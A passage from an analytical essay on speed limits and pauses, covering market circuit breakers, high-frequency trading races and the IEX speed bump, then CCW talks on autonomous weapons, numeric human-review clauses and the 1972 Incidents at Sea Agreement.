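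China also limits how far each share's price can move in a day, usually to 10 percent. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research on whether such limits attract prices or calm them. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a calming effect. The difference may arise because a price limit does not always stop trading, so investors have less to fear when a price reaches it.

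Traders can still exploit a known limit. In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied individual accounts on the Shenzhen exchange. Large investors tended to buy a share on the day it hit its upper limit and sell it the next day. The more they bought, the more the price tended to fall back in the long run.

### Tests on American data

The American market offers far more trading data, but few halts. Chen and his colleagues tested their model on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, a period that includes the four halts of March 2020. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as the market neared a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became heavier, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises.

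This matches the model's prediction, but it could have a simpler explanation. A market close to a 7 percent trigger has already fallen a long way that day, and large falls tend to bring heavy trading and volatile prices even without a halt rule. The Chinese study's comparison with a period before the rule addresses this problem more directly, though with much less data.

March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect because all but one of the halts came too soon after the opening bell for a rush to build during normal trading. Hui Chen, one of the authors, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the market approached the triggers that month, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

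*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed from the March halts, and that the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges also judged the halts effective, though it represents the exchanges that operate them.

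*Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, describes an older study of individual shares that used a better comparison. Lee, Ready and Seguin matched trading halts with similar price moves in the same shares that had not led to a halt. Volatility was higher for a day after the halts, and trading volume was higher for three days. Exchange officials chose to call these halts, often because of news, so the halts may have differed from the matched cases in ways that the price did not show.

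Chen recommends setting triggers further from the starting price in naturally more volatile markets, such as China's, so that ordinary bad news does not set them off. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone.

### Could armed forces race a pause?

A known threshold can reward whoever acts just before it is reached. Suppose two navies agree to ground all their armed drones for a week once they have lost ten between them in a month. After the ninth loss, each commander knows that one more will stop the flights, so each may gain by acting before then. Nobody has tested this with a military pause, so it is only an inference from the market evidence.

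For this to cause a rush, several things would have to be true:

- Both commanders can follow the count and expect the other side to obey the pause.
- At least one has a target, such as a radar station, that will be harder to attack in a week.
- The drones can reach it before the pause begins.
- The damage will last through the pause, so the side that attacked keeps its advantage.

A commander who expects the rival to attack before the pause has another reason to attack first. If an attack is also likely to lead to the loss of a drone, the rush to attack would bring the pause closer, as early selling does in a market. In the re-alerting race, each side fears being slower to restore its forces, but here the danger would come earlier, while both sides could still act.

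A rush could be less likely among armed forces than among investors. A commander who wants to keep flying can avoid risky missions, whereas a small investor cannot keep a market open by waiting to sell. Two governments can also talk to each other or threaten to retaliate, which thousands of anonymous sellers cannot do. But a commander who is ahead could sacrifice a drone to trigger the pause and prevent a counterattack.

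The laboratory results suggest that a pause of a few hours would give commanders less reason to rush than one lasting a week. Keeping the threshold secret, or letting officials decide when to call a pause, would also make it harder for commanders to rush to act before one begins. But rivals would then have no simple way to check whether a pause was due, and each could suspect the other of calling one when it was winning.

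## Speed bumps and batch auctions among competing exchanges

Market-wide trading halts are rare, but trading firms race every day to be millionths of a second faster than one another. A few exchanges have tried to remove the reward for speed while rival exchanges stayed fast.

The race arises because most exchanges use *continuous trading*, in which a computer processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news makes a posted price out of date, who profits depends on whose message arrives first, even if every firm learned the news at the same moment. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, call this *latency arbitrage*. If S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, for example, firms around the world rush to trade related funds and shares at their old prices. To get there first, they have paid for microwave links between cities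 and space on the roofs of exchanges.

### Two firms and one stale price

Suppose a market maker, M, is offering to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100 each when news raises their value to $100.05. M wants to cancel the offer, and another firm, S, wants to buy the shares first. S gains $50 at M's expense if its message arrives first, and nothing if M's does. Equally fast firms each win half the time. A firm can pay $10 per race for a better connection, and will then always beat a firm without one.

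| | S's average result | M's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm buys the connection | +$25 | −$25 |
| Only S buys it | +$40 | −$50 |
| Only M buys it | $0 | −$10 |
| Both firms buy it | +$15 | −$35 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by buying the connection, whatever the other does, but if both buy it, each is $10 worse off than if neither had. The prize stays at $50 however fast the firms become, because its size depends on the news. M also has to recover its losses, which it can do by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. Investors outside the race therefore pay for some of it.

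### Measuring the race in London

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they show only who won a race. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues studied about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the large companies in the FTSE 350 index. A single clock had recorded when each message reached the edge of the exchange's system.

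The researchers counted a race when at least two traders sent messages to trade or cancel at the same price in the same share, and at least one succeeded and one failed. All of them could be trying to take an offer, or some could be trying to cancel it while others tried to take it. The messages also had to be so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first. To set that limit, the researchers added the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they had observed, 29 microseconds. In that typical case, a second message counted only if it arrived within 179 microseconds of the first.

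Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in each share lasted a total of only 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of its trading by value. Six firms won 82 percent of all races.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. But together the races cost other traders about 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The gap between buying and selling prices was costing traders just over 3 basis points, so the study estimates that ending the races would cut that cost by 17 percent.

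The study's estimate of the prize in share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year, ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. This figure is much less certain than the London counts because it relies on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. Eric Budish, one of the three researchers, had also proposed a remedy for the problem they measured.

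### IEX's coil of fibre

IEX, an American stock exchange that opened in 2016, sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. This *speed bump* is too short for a person to notice, but it is longer than the winning margin in more than nine out of ten London races.

An equal delay for everyone would not change who wins. If S's order and M's cancellation both wait 350 microseconds, whichever entered the coil first still comes out first. The delay matters because IEX's own software doesn't wait. As the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) explained, the software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of line and speeds up updates to traders' prices on IEX. M's offer could therefore rise to $100.05 while S's order was still in the coil, even if M had a slow connection.

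S can avoid the delay by trading elsewhere, but SEC Rule 611 generally bars an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than a "protected" quote on another exchange, such as IEX. If IEX has the best offer at $100, a rival can't fill a customer's buy order at $100.01 while that offer stands.

IEX needed a change in SEC policy to get this protection. The rule covers only quotes that traders can reach immediately, and in 2005 the SEC had interpreted "immediate" to exclude any device that intentionally delayed a response (SEC, 2016). After reconsidering the question, the SEC accepted very short delays and approved IEX as an exchange.

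IEX's share of American stock trading has since grown. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter on the IEX Proposal for an Asymmetric Speed Bump*, which opposed IEX's later plan for an options exchange, put it at about 2 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options, put it above 4 percent, or about 8.5 percent of trading on exchanges. Some traders evidently like the slower market, but most exchange trading still happens elsewhere.

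On 2 October 2026 IEX opened its options exchange, which uses the same delay. Market makers there can have IEX automatically cancel or reprice their quotes when its software predicts that prices are about to move against them. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025), the software bases its predictions on prices on eleven other exchanges.

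### Random delays on currency platforms

Currency platforms have tried to make speed matter less by adding randomness. ParFX, which opened in 2013, delayed each order by a random 20 to 80 milliseconds. The same year, its larger rival EBS introduced a *latency floor*, which collected messages for a few milliseconds and then processed them in random order.

Suppose a platform delays each message by a random time of up to 3 milliseconds, with all times equally likely. If S's message arrives 10 microseconds before M's, S wins 50.3 percent of the time. With a lead of 1 millisecond, S wins 78 percent of the time. Random delays therefore remove most of the reward for saving microseconds but still penalise a firm that is much slower.

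They also let firms cheat by sending duplicate orders. If S sends ten copies of its order and M sends one cancellation at the same moment, S's chance of winning rises to 91 percent. The platform can prevent this by drawing lots among firms instead of messages. In London, small accidental variations in the exchange's processing let the later message win about 4 percent of races. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that firms sent duplicates to exploit this, and suspected that the exchange would easily have spotted them.

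Random delays slow M's cancellations as much as S's orders, so they protect M less than IEX's software does. Banks can also avoid the delays by using another platform or trading directly with one another, and no equivalent of Rule 611 discourages this. EBS remained one of the main currency platforms after it introduced the latency floor, so a delay of a few milliseconds did not drive its customers away, though this doesn't show whether they got better prices.

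### Auctions every tenth of a second

Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, treat them as if they had arrived at the same time, and match them all at a single price.

M would then almost always have time to cancel its offer. A 10-microsecond lead would help S only if the news came so late that S's message made the auction and M's just missed it, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Even then, M might lose little, because if several firms wanted the shares, they would have to outbid one another, and the auction price would rise towards $100.05.

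Batching slows everyone on the exchange equally. The main drawback is for traders who need to offset a risk immediately, since prices on continuous exchanges could move while they wait for the auction. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, partly because it "respects the limits of computers".

In early 2019, all 13 American stock exchanges still used continuous trading, according to *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019). Some European exchanges run frequent auctions alongside continuous trading, so fast firms can choose where to trade. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

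### Exchanges that profit from the race

Exchanges may not adopt batching to win investors' business, even if it would save investors money. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain why in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. In their model, traders treat the many American exchanges almost as a single market, and competition drives trading fees down. Exchanges instead make their profits by selling speed, such as fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. An exchange that ended the race for speed would destroy demand for these products.

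Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year from selling speed. One switches to batch auctions, attracts many new customers and earns $16 million in trading fees in the first year. The other then copies it. Competition pushes their fees close to zero, and neither can sell speed any more. The first exchange has earned $16 million over two years, when it could have earned $20 million by changing nothing, and it falls further behind every year after that. (These figures are illustrative.)

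Governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate. Among exchanges, however, the expectation that a rival will respond discourages each one from ending a speed race that its customers pay for.

A new exchange has no income from speed to protect, which may be why the American speed bump came from a newcomer. But if its idea succeeds, it too must expect larger rivals to copy the idea. According to the model, established exchanges have a motive to keep the race for speed going, though they may also believe that their customers prefer continuous trading.

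### Accurate prices and "maybe quotations"

Defenders of fast trading say it makes prices more accurate and trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets have cut trading costs, but note that most of the savings came by the mid-2000s. The six fastest firms in London also supplied 42 percent of the offers that traders took during races, so they were not only taking advantage of others. But these benefits don't justify a contest over the last few microseconds, because if the winner of a typical race had not taken part, another firm would have corrected the price 5 to 10 microseconds later.

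The objection that IEX favours certain firms is stronger. An investor might send an order for an option offered at $2.00, only for the price to change to $2.05 while the order is in the coil. MEMX (2025), a rival exchange, called such offers "maybe quotations". The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation described the arrangement as a subsidy to market makers. Investors benefit only if market makers, once they are safer from trading at stale prices, compete by offering better prices.

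Citadel Securities, a market maker and high-frequency trader, asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the SEC's approval of IEX's options exchange. Its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. But the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the judges had deferred to the SEC on whether the problem existed and whether the remedy would work. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that IEX's design helps investors, and by early December the exchange had been open for only two months.

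### Slowing down while rivals stay fast

The New York Stock Exchange lost orders when it slowed trading alone in 2010. IEX also slowed trading alone but gained customers. One reason is that IEX's 350-microsecond delay barely affects an ordinary investor, while a manual auction could hold up an order for much longer. IEX's delay also gives market makers a reason to trade there. Rule 611 protects IEX's quotes but was written to exclude manual markets that took seconds to respond, so traders could bypass New York's prices during its auctions.

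A country that slows its weapons unilaterally is usually closer to New York's position. It may make fewer mistakes, but its rival has no reason to prefer fighting a slower opponent and doesn't have to wait for one. IEX has not slowed its rivals either, and trading firms still have reason to buy faster connections to other exchanges.

IEX may soon lose its legal protection for share trading, because the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611 in June 2026. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that markets are now so automated and well connected that they no longer need the rule, and that brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms for their customers. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official said in October that the repeal was likely in the first quarter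 of 2027.

Quincy Data (2025), which sells fast market data, had asked for a narrower change. It wanted the SEC to protect only exchanges that had a minimum share of trading, perhaps 2.5 percent, and did not deliberately delay orders. IEX is now large enough to meet that minimum, but it would be excluded because it deliberately delays orders.

Without Rule 611, brokers could still send orders to IEX when it had the best price, but they would be freer to skip a quote that might change during the delay. IEX's market share after a repeal would better indicate how many traders choose the slower exchange when its rivals no longer have to respect its prices.

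## Writing time limits and human checkpoints into an autonomous weapons treaty

Governments that want people to keep control of autonomous weapons have discussed limits on time and on the number of attacks, but they have not agreed on figures. The delay on the IEX stock exchange, by comparison, is 350 microseconds, which trading firms can measure.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China and India, decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has met under the convention in Geneva. In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on elements of an "instrument"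 but left open whether that would be a binding treaty.

### What counts as control

Campaigners for a treaty usually ask for meaningful human control, a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. It requires a person to understand the weapon and be able to change what it does, but not to approve every shot. A commander who sends a weapon to search one square kilometre of empty desert for twenty minutes may control the result better than an operator who approves a hundred targets from icons on a screen.

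The CCW drafts instead refer to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The adjective makes sense, because a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile needs different supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles in a city. But it lets each government decide what its context requires.

The drafts became weaker over time. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version of November 2024 would have prohibited using weapons that operate without such control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has no such prohibition. It states that judgement and control are "needed" to comply with the laws of war, and that states "should" ensure them through a list of measures. Three of these measures affect how fast and how far a weapon can act by itself:

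- Limit the scale of an operation, including "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Ensure that the weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner", and/or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.

An example shows why duration, area and number belong together. Suppose a weapon is looking for military trucks where three civilian trucks an hour pass through each square kilometre, and it mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a target. If it searches 10 square kilometres for one hour, it meets 30 civilian trucks and attacks 0.3 of them on average. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it meets 3,000 and attacks 30. A cap of four engagements would hold the damage to four trucks at most, however long the search lasted. (These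 figures are illustrative.)

The December draft gives no figure for any of these limits, so a government could set the duration at a month and still say it had set a limit. The "and/or" in the last measure leaves another gap, because a weapon that disables itself after six hours would satisfy the wording even if nobody could recall it or otherwise intervene before then.

### The text of September 2026

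As the talks neared their end, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep a July draft's practical measures on human control and its requirement that the weapons' functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The group cut some of this before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records delegates' complaints. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France's delegate listed several missing elements, including the December draft's limits on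 a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

Austria did not name the delegations responsible. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) relays a report based on anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours and deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

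The final text also changes "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy's delegate later noted that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

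The report's definition could matter as much as its rules. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect and without an operator's intervention. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a drone with software for autonomous attack would count even if its owner promised to fly it only by remote control. That would help a treaty, since inspectors could not rely on such a promise.

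But the definition becomes hard to apply when weapons share a network. One sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. EJIL: Talk! points out that the machines that make up the "weapon" can then change from one attack to the next. A rule that starts a clock when the weapon detects a target would need to specify which machine starts it.

Another exception covers weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of the session before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said this meant a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses its own targets within a general category is still autonomous. On this reading, a commander who picks a column of twenty tanks may have made a single human decision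 that covers all twenty, and a later cap on attacks might not apply to them.

### What the November conference decided

Supporters of a treaty wanted the parties to begin formal negotiations at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the September text was an incomplete record of progress but a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft.

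JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

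The main military powers do not all hold the same position:

- The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September its delegate praised the agreed text on human judgement and asked for a mandate of several years, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- Russia's delegate accepted that people must control these weapons but said that states should choose the "specific forms and methods". Russia considers existing law sufficient and sees military and humanitarian advantages in the technology.
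- China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning a narrow class of weapons, whose features include that nobody can stop them once they start. An off switch would take a weapon out of that class.
- India wanted more time for discussion, no stigma on new technology and no rival set of rules elsewhere. Its delegate suggested that states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

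Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. JURIST describes 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a weaker commitment than the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests. France, for example, said it could accept negotiations but would also work on a mandate that everybody could support.

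ICRC (2026) supports a "two-tier" approach, which bans the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Its working paper proposes banning those that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank stays a military object, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters when the weapon finds it. These limits restrict what a weapon may attack, not how fast it acts, so they would not hinder a system that shoots down missiles.

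### Two standards without a treaty

American policy already sets a time limit on autonomous weapons' attacks, but doesn't specify a number of minutes or hours. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review.

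The directive binds American officials but promises nothing to other countries, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it.

The following month, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary standard. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia, China and India have not. The endorsing states agree that they should train people to resist *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left it out.

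Both documents could improve how careful militaries behave, but they contain little that a rival could measure. The word "appropriate" has the same weakness as "major" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, because the party making the promise also decides what the word covers.

### Four clauses with numbers in them

A measurable clause needs a quantity, a limit and a way to tell when counting starts. The table compares four possible clauses, using example figures.

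| Clause | What it measures | Who could observe it | Easiest evasion | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 seconds between alert and release | Time from the alert to the shot | The user, from its own records; a rival only if the shot comes impossibly soon | Issue early alerts about everything | Fast or briefly visible targets escape |
| At most four engagements per human approval | Targets attacked under one approval | The user; inspectors can count the munitions a weapon carries | Treat a convoy as one target, or a swarm as many separate weapons | Slower response to massed attack |
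| At most two hours without renewed approval | Time since a person last approved the mission | The user; inspectors could test the timer | Let software renew the approval | An enemy can stop the weapon by jamming its link |
| A six-hour halt after an unexpected exchange of fire | Shots between the two forces that neither command ordered | Both sides see the shots, but not who ordered them | Say that the shots were intended | Automated weapons stop when tension is highest |

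The first clause sets a minimum delay of 30 seconds between an alert and firing, and a rival can sometimes detect a violation from outside. If a missile launches five seconds after a drone comes over the horizon, nobody can have waited 30 seconds after detecting the drone. A launch after two minutes doesn't prove compliance, since the operator may have received the alert a second before firing. The weapon's user can also evade the rule by having its software raise an alert about every moving object, so that the 30 seconds have already passed by the time the software identifies one as a target.

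Counting attacks is easier when the weapon's ammunition limits them. A drone with four missiles can attack at most four targets with them before it rearms, and an inspector can see how many it carries. This restores some of the advantages of counting physical parts. But a hundred such drones can make 400 attacks. If the rule allows each drone four engagements per approval, the operator can launch all 400 with a hundred quick approvals, or with one button that sends a hundred approvals at once.

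The two-hour rule is a human checkpoint that recurs during the mission. It limits how long a weapon can rely on out-of-date instructions, which would have helped in the civilian bus example. The rule mostly burdens forces whose communications the enemy can disrupt. If a drone needs three hours to reach its target and search the area, but jamming cuts its link after one, it has to turn back or shut down. Armed forces develop autonomy partly to keep fighting through jamming, so they will strongly resist this clause.

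Unlike the others, the six-hour halt is triggered by an event that both sides can see. But "unexpected" is a poor word for a treaty because only the side that fired knows what it expected. A better trigger would be any shot by one party's forces at the other's while both governments say they are at peace. Even then, a side that was ahead might trigger the halt to prevent a counterattack, as in the example of the two navies that ground their drones.

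Delay and number also need joining. A 30-second delay by itself doesn't slow a large attack, because many delays can run at the same time. If a system finds 1,000 targets at noon, all 1,000 attacks could begin at 12:00:30. A tighter clause might read:

*A system may attack a target only after an operator has examined that target, and no other, for at least 30 seconds and has approved the attack.*

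The words "and no other" prevent an operator from reviewing a whole list during the same 30 seconds. Starting the clock when the operator opens the target's file, instead of when the sensor raises an alert, removes the reason to issue alerts about everything. Drafters would still have to define a target, list any exemptions and require a record of each decision, though proving to a rival that the record is genuine is a separate problem.

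### Thirty seconds for each target

An operator who spends 30 seconds on each engagement can approve at most 120 an hour. The real number would be lower, since people rest, reject some targets and need longer for difficult cases. The table shows how this maximum changes when a government changes the arrangement around the operator.

| Arrangement | Approvals an hour | Most targets attacked an hour | Human time per target |
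|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one target per approval | 120 | 120 | 30 seconds |
| Ten operators, one target per approval | 1,200 | 1,200 | 30 seconds |
| One operator, 20 targets per approval | 120 | 2,400 | 1.5 seconds |
| Ten operators, 20 targets per approval | 1,200 | 24,000 | 1.5 seconds |
| One operator, missile defence exempt | 120 | 120, plus any number of interceptions | 30 seconds, or none for interceptions |

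Adding operators lets the whole force attack faster without changing how much attention each target receives. This may be acceptable if the aim is to catch mistakes. The clause is less useful if rivals want to keep a battle from moving faster than their leaders can follow, because a country with 1,000 operators could approve 120,000 attacks an hour. It would also favour the side with more trained people. To limit the speed of a whole force, the parties would need to cap its total autonomous attacks per hour, and a rival would find that even harder to check than a single weapon.

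Bulk approval does more damage to human review. If an operator spends 30 seconds approving 20 targets at once, each target gets a second and a half, yet 120 such approvals appear in the records as 120 careful reviews. Some grouping is reasonable, since a person may be able to judge a column of tanks on an open road as a whole, but buildings in different streets need to be judged separately. A clause could allow grouping only for targets of one type within a short distance of one another. It would then have to specify the distance and perhaps the number of civilians allowed nearby.

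A shortage of operators also creates pressure to approve targets in groups. Suppose sensors detect 150 targets an hour and the only operator can review 120. After an hour, 30 targets are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes for review. Many mobile targets will have moved by then. Commanders can add operators, accept losing those targets, or ask for permission to approve targets in groups. Group approval costs nothing and takes effect at once.

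The case for exempting missile defence is strong. If 20 missiles will reach a ship within a minute, one operator who spends 30 seconds on each can approve only two interceptions. No navy is likely to accept a rule that prevents it from intercepting the other 18. Ten operators could approve all 20 interceptions, but only if none of them hesitated and every interceptor could still reach its target in time.

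An exemption can still leave most of a battle outside the rule. Suppose a force makes 500 automated attacks in an hour, 400 against incoming drones and 100 against vehicles on the ground. If the exemption for "missile defence" includes drones, the rule covers only the 100 attacks on vehicles, which a single operator could approve with time to spare. That might be the right result, because shooting down an uncrewed aircraft kills nobody on board. But the system may misidentify its target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile that homes in on radar.

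### When approval becomes a formality

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, twice as long as the model clause requires. The British inquiry found that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The minute added little protection because the screen showed a missile and the aircraft's identification equipment was apparently not working.

Human approval can also become a formality when it is repeated many times. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people carried out the strikes, and the Israeli military said its analysts had to check targets independently. If the officers' account is right, requiring human approval would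 have changed nothing, and a 30-second minimum would have added about ten seconds per target.

A time limit cannot measure judgement. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. An attentive operator rejects 45 of the 50, so five mistaken attacks go ahead. A tired or overconfident operator rejects only five of them, so 45 go ahead. Both spend 30 seconds on every target, so their time records are identical.

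An armed force could tell the two operators apart by inserting false targets into their work and blocking any attack on them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. Out of 20 false targets, the attentive operator would reject about 18 and the other about two. A treaty could require each state to run such tests and retrain or replace operators who fail. If one target in 20 were false, the tests would take six of the 120 reviews an hour. Commanders might refuse even that in combat, and a government could grade its own operators generously.

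The operator also needs information besides the machine's conclusion. A person who sees only the label "tank, 97 percent" can do little except accept it, while live video might show a tractor. The December draft asked states for understandable displays and for measures against automation bias "as much as possible". These provisions are vague, but they address a problem that a minimum review time alone does not. A useful checkpoint combines a minimum time, evidence that the machine has not already interpreted, and officers who will not punish an operator for refusing.

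Critics object that human checkpoints become formalities, and many real approvals are, but setting a minimum review time still has some value. Without a minimum, a commander under pressure can cut each review to two seconds and still call it human judgement. If the treaty sets one, anyone who can read the records can identify such a review as a breach.

### Whether governments would sign a number

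Defenders of vague wording reply that governments will accept nothing else, and the record from 2024 to 2026 offers them considerable support. The group reached consensus only after removing some of the detail. Russia wants to leave the methods of control to each state, and Turkey agreed to the text on the understanding that it added no obligations. A general duty can still be useful, because military lawyers can invoke it and later negotiators can make it more exact. But a rule can't reassure rivals much when each of them judges its own compliance.

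The same convention has already set numerical limits for landmines, which also attack without anyone's approval. The 1996 version of its landmine protocol requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of the original mines still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted these limits.

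They had reasons to do so that may not apply to AI. The protocol let them keep using mines and allowed up to nine years to meet the technical standards, and a mine that disarms itself is also safer for the army that laid it. Engineers can also test before a war whether a mine meets the protocol's numerical limits, whereas a 30-second review is something a person has to do during the war. Many other governments thought the protocol too weak and negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW in 1997. None of the four powers has joined it. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could take the same route, but the same four powers would probably not join.

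The mine precedent favours the clauses that can be built into hardware or tested in advance. A timer that disables a weapon after a fixed period without renewed approval is close to what these governments accepted in 1996, and a limit on the munitions it carries would be simpler still. A minimum review time for each target is much less like anything they have signed. To work towards one, the expert group could begin with the exchanges of national practice that the United States and India both say they want. It could ask each government how long its operators normally have to review a target and how many targets one approval may cover.

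## Rules for encounters between autonomous ships, aircraft and cyber systems

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, set rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas. It dealt with conduct that a rival can see, such as how close a ship comes and where its guns point, and neither side had to inspect the other's ships. A rival cannot see how long an operator takes to review a target.

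### What the two navies agreed

During the 1960s the US and Soviet navies routinely harassed each other. Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, describes low passes by aircraft, ships bumping each other on purpose, and mock attacks. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to FAS, the negotiators needed only two rounds to reach an agreement.

The main duties appear in summaries by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, and by FAS:

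- Ships stay "well clear" of each other and do not disrupt the other side's formations.
- Ships that are spying keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The navies also agreed on signals. For example, a carrier's crew could tell a Soviet captain that they were about to launch aircraft, so the captain would know why the carrier was turning and could keep out of its way.

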